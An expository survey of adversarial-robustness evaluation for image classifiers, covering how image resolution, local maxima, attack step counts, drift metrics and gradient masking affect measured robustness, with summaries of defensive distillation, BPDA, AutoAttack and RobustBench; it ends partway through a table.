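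### Attacks at four resolutions

If localisation increases with resolution, robust classification might become easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. At each resolution, they trained four kinds of network under four conditions: no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training. Across the three datasets, they trained 192 networks.

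They used gradient attacks to look for the smallest L2 change that would fool a network on each image, and measured the change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. For each network they recorded the MSE at which 90% of attacks on correctly classified images succeeded, then compared the most robust network at each resolution.

As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels per side, this MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. The table converts these results into the typical change, which is the square root of the MSE in byte steps, and the L2 length, which is the size of the whole change.

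| Dataset | Typical change at 64 | Typical change at 400 | L2 length at 64 | L2 length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change needed at each pixel became smaller, but the L2 length of the whole change became larger. A 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 image, so the smaller changes still add up to a greater length. Whether adversarial examples came closer therefore depends on the distance measure. With a fixed L2 budget of 3, the VegSeed network would have looked more robust at the higher resolution.

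Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend scaling an Lp budget as ε·d^(1/p), which keeps the change per pixel and the signal-to-noise ratio the same at every image size. By this standard, the trained networks became more vulnerable at the higher resolution, but by less than the √d rule for untrained networks predicts. The change per pixel needed for an attack shrank by factors of 2.4 to 4.8, while the rule predicts a factor of 6.25.

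A fixed L-infinity budget has the opposite problem to a fixed L2 budget, because the L2 distance from the center of the ball to a corner grows as √d. At 8/255, this distance rises from 1.74 for a 32 by 32 image to 12.2 for a 224 by 224 image. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore isn't directly comparable between small and large images. The experiments used only L2 attacks, so they don't show how quickly the smallest successful L-infinity change shrinks as d grows.

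One of the four networks used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its image encoder always receives 224 by 224 pixels. On Food-30, the MSE needed to fool the undefended version still fell by a factor of 6.5 as image resolution increased. A larger encoder input can't explain the fall, because the same encoder was used at every resolution. A higher-resolution picture gives the attacker more ways to alter what the encoder receives.

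Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, also became easier. On VegSeed, they needed 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30 but rose slightly on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of neural networks.

### The dimension of a class region

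Salvatore and colleagues base their explanation on class regions. They define a class region as the set of all possible images to which a network gives a probability above 90% for that class. The region for "cat" includes photographs of cats and any noise that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

A sample from the region starts as an image of random pixel values. Gradient steps raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%, and the pixel values are clipped to the valid range after each step. Repeating this from many random images gives a collection of samples.

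They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances v₁, v₂, … of the samples along perpendicular axes:

participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.1, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of class regions | Of natural images in a class |
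|---|---|---|---|
| undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| undefended ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's class regions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the samples for it were images that closely matched a text description. A string of random letters gave about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

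Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so any picture is close to the region of every class. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every dimension.

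But the L-infinity ball at 8/255 reaches a squared distance of only 3, so even the closest ellipsoid in this model is well outside it. The number of dimensions also does not determine size. A tiny ball can extend in all 3,072 dimensions and still be far from almost every image, so the formula needs R as well.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250. These regions were also farther from random noise, and the distances were similar when starting from natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the lowest-dimensional regions were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses. The ImageNet networks they tested showed the same relationship between dimension and robustness.

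This correlation doesn't prove that high dimension causes adversarial examples. The starting images are random and already vary in nearly all 3,072 dimensions. A small change is enough to make an undefended network confident, so its samples stay close to that noise and keep its high participation ratio. A robust network requires a larger change, which can make the samples more alike. The measured dimension may therefore result partly from robustness.

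The 90% threshold may add to the difference. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence even to test images they label correctly, so the search has to reach a confidence well above what is typical for them, while an adversarial example only has to change the label. Salvatore and colleagues also avoided networks that mask their gradients, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

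Robustness doesn't seem to require class regions with a dimension close to that of natural images. One network with 43% robust accuracy had class regions with participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. None of the 18 networks had been trained explicitly to lower this dimension. Training a network to lower it, without adversarial training, and then measuring robust accuracy would test the explanation more directly.

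## Local maxima and how long the search must run

A gradient attack climbs from its starting point until no small step within the ball raises the loss. It has then reached a local maximum, which may be well below the highest loss in the ball even if every gradient along the way was accurate.

### Why a local search can stop short

Every local maximum would also be a global maximum if the loss were concave over the ball, meaning that its graph never dipped below a straight line joining two of its points. A linear loss is concave, but a neural network's loss usually isn't, partly because a network can get an image wrong in several ways.

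Suppose that darkening one patch of a cat photograph pushes a network towards "truck", while brightening it pushes the network towards "dog". The network classifies the image as a truck at the darkest value allowed, but at the brightest, "cat" still scores slightly higher than "dog". An attack that starts on the bright side keeps brightening the patch, because each step raises the loss, and ends without fooling the network. The ball contains an adversarial example, but to reach it from there, the attack would first have to lower the loss.

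### A hundred thousand starts per image

To find out how much local maxima matter in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and continued each run until the loss levelled off.

The runs ended at many different maxima. The angles between them were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the ball. The final losses for any one image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, so it hardly mattered which maximum a run found.

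Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this with modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that their runs could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

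### Why clustered losses are weak evidence

A made-up example shows how large that gap could be. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image contributes to the loss separately. Each contribution is zero when the value has changed by +0.1ε and rises linearly on both sides, to 0.0008 at −ε and 0.0012 at +ε. A run pushes a value to −ε if it starts below +0.1ε, which happens 55% of the time, and to +ε otherwise.

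Every corner of this ball is a local maximum. Searches from random starts end at corners almost exactly at right angles to one another, with an average loss of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 100,000 runs would reach about 3.06. The highest loss in the ball is 3.69, at the corner where every value has moved to +ε, but random starts would practically never find it.

Real networks need not behave like this, but the example has the same clustered losses and near-right angles that Mądry and colleagues observed, so those observations can't show that PGD comes close to the worst point. Other people's attempts to beat PGD provide better evidence.

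### What later attacks found

Mądry's group set a public challenge to attack its MNIST network, *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The leaderboard lists the network's accuracy as 92.52% after a single 100-step run of PGD and 89.62% after 50 runs from random starts. The best later attack came four years after the challenge began, in August 2021, and reduced accuracy to 88.00%, fooling the network on 162 more of the 10,000 test images than the 50 PGD runs had. The group stopped taking submissions in 2022.

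The result was similar on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy of the group's network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

The conjecture held up fairly well on these two networks, though "much better" was too vague to test strictly. One of the stronger MNIST attacks, which reached 88.13%, was PGD with differently chosen starting points, so a gradient-based attack could find more adversarial examples than plain PGD had. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also did better on MNIST than any of the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only gradient-based attacks, but it shows that the three gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples.

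### Ten steps against two hundred

Mądry and colleagues continued each run until the loss stopped rising. Many evaluations stop after a fixed number of steps, often 10 or 20, to save computing time. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for other systems to use, to see how much stopping early weakens the search.

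A linear classifier trained on each frozen encoder's features sorted photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. The attack targeted the images that each classifier had labelled correctly, out of a fixed set of 994. It could change each image by at most 0.25 in L2 norm, which on a 224 by 224 image is a typical change of about a sixth of an 8-bit intensity level per pixel value. The attack made five runs at each of two step sizes. An image counted as lost if the class originally ranked second overtook the correct one.

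The encoder ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its images after 10 steps, 8.4% after 200, and about 6% in a further check with 500 steps. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

Stopping an attack early can also reverse a comparison between classifiers, even if the attack adjusts its own step size, as Auto-PGD does. In a separate check with Auto-PGD, the classifier built on ConvNeXt-Small still classified 55.5% of its images correctly after 10 steps, compared with 39.8% for ResNet-18. After 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Small had fallen to 28.0% and ResNet-18 only to 38.1%.

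Huang and colleagues report that going from 10 to 200 steps raised the attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. In their appendix, they describe the same two figures as the range of GPU-hours per encoder, but a 19-fold increase is about what one would expect from 20 times as many steps.

These results undermine the common practice of treating a short run of PGD as a thorough search. They don't refute Mądry's conjecture, because on many of these encoders the objective was plainly still rising after ten steps.

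### Slack, shortfall and drift

Running 200 steps on every model would be unnecessary if the first ten showed which models needed them. Huang and colleagues looked for such a sign in the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. An attack succeeds when it reduces the margin to zero or below.

They start with the largest drop in the margin that a linear approximation predicts within the ball. This is ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient at the original image. They call it L and use it as the unit for three quantities:

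- Margin slack is the original margin divided by L.
- One-step shortfall is the amount by which a single gradient step falls short of the predicted drop, divided by L.
- Drift is the further drop that the many-step attack achieves beyond the single step, divided by L.

The margin left after the attack, in the same unit, is slack + shortfall − 1 − drift. The two invented images below have the same starting margin and the same final margin, but the attack reaches that final margin differently for each image.

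| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 6 | 6 |
| Predicted drop, L | 4 | 4 |
| Drop after one step | 4 | 1 |
| Drop after ten steps | 4 | 4 |
| Margin left | 2 | 2 |
| Slack | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.75 |
| Drift | 0 | 0.75 |

The formula gives 0.5 for both images because the remaining margin of 2 is half of L, and a survival rate counts both as survivors. For image A, the linear prediction was exact and nine more steps achieved nothing, so another 190 will probably achieve little. For image B, the first step went badly, but later steps made up for it by changing direction. If the attack continues, it may well reduce the margin by another 2.

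Real images behaved similarly. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200 attack steps and attacked them again with 500. The longer attack fooled the classifier on 79 of the 283 images where both shortfall and drift were high, and on none of the 478 where both were low.

### Why early drift predicts the later fall

Across encoders, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.811 between the median drift after 10 steps and the loss of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. A correlation of +1 would mean that both measures put the encoders in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. The share of images that survived 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the same loss of accuracy.

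Survival after 10 steps doesn't show whether an encoder resists the attack or the attack is still making progress. Drift distinguishes these cases better because it measures how much the attack has gained by leaving its initial direction. In a sample of 600 attacked images, drift almost perfectly tracked the gain from movement at right angles to the first gradient. If the margin falls sharply when the attack leaves its initial direction, the loss surface is curved and a longer search can find stronger attacks.

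The correlation also depends on the unit, falling to +0.580 when Huang and colleagues used the raw difference between the ten-step and one-step drops.

Many of the 42 encoders are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 42 independent models would. Allowing for this gives a 95% interval for the correlation of +0.423 to +0.945, which is wide but well above zero. On 11 encoders not used in the original analysis, the correlation was +0.882.

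An evaluator with time to run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders could use drift to choose them. The 11 with the highest drift were all among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest early survival included only five of those 17, about as many as a random choice would. But drift only ranks the encoders, so the evaluator still needs the long attack to measure how robust each one is.

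### The same test under L-infinity

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an L-infinity limit of 0.375/255, comparing 10 steps with 100. ViT-B/16 again lost the most accuracy, 27.7 points, while DINO ViT-B/16 lost 1.7. Early drift correlated with the loss of accuracy at +0.819.

This ball's radius is about a twentieth of 8/255 and less than half a byte step, so the original is the only 8-bit image inside it. Huang and colleagues chose this radius because most of these encoders fail quickly at larger ones. At 1/255, the median encoder kept only 6% of its images after 10 steps, which left little room to fall further, and the correlation dropped to +0.388.

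The experiment therefore provides little evidence about adversarially trained models at the usual budgets. Huang and colleagues tested four robust encoders under the L2 limit, and none lost any more images between 10 and 200 steps. But these encoders had a median slack 4 to 39 units higher than that of comparable ordinary encoders, so a change of 0.25 was a very easy test. A fair test would use a limit at which the robust encoders begin to fail.

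### More steps or more starts

An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time can use it for longer runs or for more runs. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments allow a comparison of the two.

| Steps per run | Accuracy after one run | Accuracy after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Both helped, and restarts lowered accuracy further, but 20 runs took 20 times as much computation as one. Restarts can be useful even when the losses are tightly clustered, because a small difference in loss can decide the label when an image is close to the boundary between two classes.

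Restarts help most on images where a run has a modest chance of success. If each run has a 5% chance, 50 independent runs find an adversarial example 92% of the time. If each run's chance is only 0.1%, 50 runs find one 5% of the time.

Mądry's MNIST network, like the L-infinity-trained network of Tramèr and Boneh, ignores pixel values below a threshold, which probably makes restarts useful. The gradient for such a pixel is zero, even if a larger change would push its value over the threshold and alter the network's answer. Each random start pushes a different set of values over the threshold. Restarts seem to matter less on CIFAR networks, judging by the small gains Doldo and colleagues found.

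Extra steps don't always help. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust networks, using seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Every version levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. A run that bounces back and forth around a peak needs smaller steps, a run that is still climbing needs more steps, and a run that has settled on a low peak needs a new starting point.

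### Starting points that differ in what the network outputs

Random points in the ball are far apart in pixel space, but the network gives them nearly the same logits because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Many random starts may therefore lead towards the same wrong class. In the cat example, an attacker would want at least one run to start on the "truck" side.

*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes a remedy called output diversified initialisation. Before each run, the attack draws a random weight for every class and takes gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. One draw might push "truck" up and "dog" down, and the next might reverse them. Two steps were enough, and the ordinary attack then starts from the resulting image. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the logits of two starting points were on average 6.41 apart with this method and 0.38 apart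 with uniform random starts. This method produced the 88.13% result on the MNIST leaderboard.

Targeting several wrong classes in turn also spreads out the search. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack from five random starts with a targeted attack that made nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. It gave 44.28% instead of 46.03% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, and a figure over 12 points lower on another model. The targeted attack had four more runs, but a few extra random starts would be unlikely to produce a 12-point gap. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

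*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents a method that varies the outputs within a single run. The method steps in the direction of the signs of a conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. This saves the computation that restarts would need.

### Different solvers find different changes

The algorithm also affects which adversarial examples an attack finds. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with PWCF, a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation problems. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs and divided the L1 norm of each change by its L2 norm, a ratio that is higher when the change is spread more widely.

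Even with the same norm and loss, the two solvers produced perturbations with different spreads, and PWCF's varied more from image to image. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin loss also changed the pattern.

Liang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the ball. If the limit is much larger than the smallest change that fools the network, the ball contains regions of adversarial examples, and each solver tends to end up in a different part of them. They conclude that measuring robust accuracy reliably requires as many kinds of solver as possible, and that no finite collection may be enough.

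Their comparison used an ordinary network that both solvers fooled on every image, so the different patterns did not affect its robust accuracy. Using different solvers matters only when one succeeds on an image where another fails. In Croce and Hein's results, how often this happens depends on the model. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack left 44.28% accuracy and all four together left 44.04%. On another CIFAR-10 model, the two strongest attacks left 31.19% and 33.61% individually, but the combination left 29.35%.

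Liang and colleagues prefer to report the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which has a single value even if many images lie at that distance. But a search for the nearest example can also stop at a local optimum, so the distance it finds may be larger than the true minimum.

### When adversarial training smooths the loss

Adversarial training usually makes the search easier. An L-infinity attack of radius ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so training that lowers the highest loss in the ball also shrinks g. Keeping the loss low throughout the ball leaves little room for tall, separate peaks.

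Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Going from one gradient step to 20 steps of PGD lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 32.7% to 3.5%. It lowered the accuracy of a network trained against PGD by only about 10 points, as one step had already caused most of the errors that 20 steps would.

The smoothing depends on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained the same architecture against FGSM at 8/255. The network classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network had learned to recognise them, while the loss elsewhere in the ball stayed high. At smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD, and training against it works reasonably well.

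Small networks can also fail by giving the same answer for every image, as some did when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. The loss is then perfectly flat and the network is useless.

Smoothing a network's loss is of limited use for robustness if it also brings the original image closer to the decision boundary. Huang and colleagues adjusted an encoder called Swin-B in two ways and attacked each version with 50 steps of PGD. The first method trained the loss to be more nearly linear around each image. It reduced median drift by about 1.0 but also reduced slack by 0.6, and 7.5 percentage points more images withstood the attack. The second reduced drift by only about 0.5 but left slack unchanged, and 25.7 percentage points more images withstood the attack.

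### Reading the path of an attack

Some researchers hope to judge robustness from the whole path of an attack as well as its final result. In Durgule's attacks on small classifiers of clothing images, loss curves barely differed between networks of very different robustness. The two networks adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 ended the 20-step attacks with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

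That comparison pairs loss curves from attacks at a budget of 0.1 with accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, as their similar loss curves would suggest.

At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The second network was slightly more robust at 0.1 and far more robust at 0.2, so consistent gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. The study covered one small architecture and one dataset of 28 by 28 pixel images, and it did not test whether anything in the early steps predicts what a longer attack would find.

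## When gradients mislead the search

Local maxima can stop a search that has accurate gradients, but on some networks the gradient itself may be zero or random, or it may point the wrong way. The attack then fails even though the ball contains adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. It raises a network's measured robust accuracy without making the network harder to fool.

The usual causes are very large logits, computing steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation.

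### How large logits stop an attack

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the correct class, then

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. All the weights approach zero as p_y approaches 1.

Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit exceeds each of the others by a margin m. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e^(−m). Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. In this format, adding less than about 6 × 10^-8 to 1 gives exactly 1, and the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^-45.

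| Margin m | Computed p_y | Computed probability of each wrong class | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.0064 | accurate |
| 20 | exactly 1 | 2 × 10^-9 | the correct class's term disappears |
| 500 | exactly 1 | exactly 0 | every entry is zero |

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10^-30 moves a pixel value as far as an entry of 1, but an entry of exactly zero doesn't move it at all. At a margin of 500, every entry is zero, so PGD returns its starting point and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

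Multiplying every logit by 100 turns a margin of 5 into one of 500 but doesn't change which logit is highest. The rescaled network gives every image the same label as the original network did, so it has the same adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein showed how gradients can mislead an attack, using a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Nearly all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were zero, and an attack using that loss lowered accuracy only to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective. The network's developers had reported 43.2% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently used a more suitable attack.

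### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed for this reason. It uses a temperature T, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. The developer trains one network at a high T, records the probabilities it gives to the training images, and trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce them at the same T. The second network then classifies new images at T = 1.

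During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by T, so the network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual to produce confident answers. The logits stay that large when the division is removed after training. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size (L1 norm) of 482 for the logits, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

The defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But a higher temperature also makes the logits larger, so a vanishing gradient alone would produce the same trend.

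Carlini and Wagner's attacks use differences between logits, which don't vanish when the softmax saturates. The attacks succeeded on every image under L0, L2 and L-infinity. On MNIST, the average L-infinity change needed to reach a random wrong label was 0.18 for the distilled network and 0.16 for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.023 and 0.013. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, but 0.023 is still well within the usual budget of 0.031.

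They also found that confident adversarial examples made on an ordinary network often fooled the distilled one. This test needs no gradient from the defended network. Dividing the logits by T repaired an older attack from Szegedy's group, but FGSM still failed after the same correction, for reasons that remained unexplained.

### Rounding, randomness and long computations

Some defences preprocess the image in a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels. A tiny change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

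Adversarial examples can easily survive the rounding. The rounded levels are 1/7, or about 0.143, apart. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push about 44% of evenly spread pixel values across a rounding threshold, and each value that crosses changes by more than four times the budget. Rounding MNIST images to black and white, however, does block most small changes. The derivative is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell real robustness from masking.

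*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards but, when it computes the gradient, replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, because the rounded image is close to the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective, because it was then attacking a different network.

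Gradients can also mislead the search when a defence alters the image at random before each classification. Each gradient is computed for only one random alteration, so a change to the image that works against that alteration may fail against the next. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradients from several random draws and stepping in the average direction.

One such defence resized a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, giving about 12,500 combinations. An attacker needs only a sample of these large enough to estimate the average gradient, although the defence's developers had called an attack over a large number of them "computationally *impossible*". An attack using this average reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

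Defences that repeatedly process an image can make the gradient vanish or explode. Over 100 stages, halving the gradient at each stage shrinks it by a factor of about 10^30, and doubling it enlarges it by the same factor. BPDA can bypass the whole chain. Alternatively, the attacker can search over different variables that produce only images the chain would leave unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

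Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within each defence's threat model.

| Defence | Obstacle | Accuracy under its developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
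|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | no useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| the same, with adversarial training | no useful derivative | 80% | 30% |
| image compression, patching and similar changes | no derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | long computation | 46% | 9% |

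Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training weakened it, although it had appeared to improve it greatly. At the same perturbation budget, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, compared with 30% for the combination. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the combined network had not learned to withstand a strong attack because it had trained against a weak one.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute their claims.

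### Five warning signs

An evaluator can look for masking by checking whether different attacks give consistent results. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attacks are working properly.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative attack that uses the same norm ball, because the iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes. If the iterative attack does worse, its later gradients have probably led it into a poor local maximum.

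Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because an attacker who knows the whole model can also run any black-box attack. If ignoring the gradient works better than following it, the gradient is misleading. A black-box attack did work better in the original published evaluation of thermometer encoding. Adversarial images generated using another adversarially trained network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

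Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is large enough. At ε = 1, the ball contains every possible image, so the attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a truck. Even at ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same middle grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. If the classifier still has 30% accuracy under an attack with that budget, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

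An attack should succeed more often with a larger budget, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows, the attack has usually stalled.

Finally, random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Random points in high dimensions rarely come close to the worst case, so if even one of 100,000 is misclassified, a working gradient attack should have found an adversarial example too.

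These signs can appear on networks that are truly robust. The black-box Square Attack did at least as well as the best gradient attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. One of them, Mądry's network, probably has partly misleading gradients because it thresholds pixel values, but most of its robustness is real.

A defence can also pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, especially when a defence adds random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

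### AutoAttack and a loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that an evaluator could test a model without tuning anything. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD with different losses. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Suppose the three highest logits are 6, 4 and 1, and 6 belongs to the correct class. The loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit.

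AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn. The numerator becomes the gap between the logits of the correct class and the target. If the target were the third-highest class, the original denominator would equal this gap, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow. To avoid this, the targeted version replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

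The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack.

| Defence | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
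| neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer and makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Square Attack was the strongest attack on this defence but one of the weakest on the third network. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack across all 49 models in the main comparison. It trailed the best attack by at most 12 percentage points, while cross-entropy trailed by up to 89, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59.

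Measured robust accuracy fell by more than 30 points on eight of the 49 models. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and accuracy fell by more than ten points on seven of them. Masking did not cause all of these falls. Many earlier evaluations had used too few steps or a badly chosen step size, which probably explains most of the smaller falls.

### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

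A developer can tune a new defence, even unintentionally, until AutoAttack fails against it. Athalye and colleagues call for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker may revise the attack.

A weak adaptive attack also gives false assurance. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences for AI agents, notes that in 2020 Florian Tramèr and other researchers broke thirteen image defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. A developer who wants the defence to work has little reason to look for another attack after the first one fails.

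RobustBench notes that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". It uses AutoAttack as its standard test but accepts stronger results from outside. It also restricts entries to models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, which excludes the most obvious causes of masking.

Some gradient masking still escapes detection. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards include several models that add a component to an existing robust network, so each model can be compared with the network it was built on. MeanSparse replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself, which removes their gradient. The neural ODE model passes its signals through a numerical equation solver.

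| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
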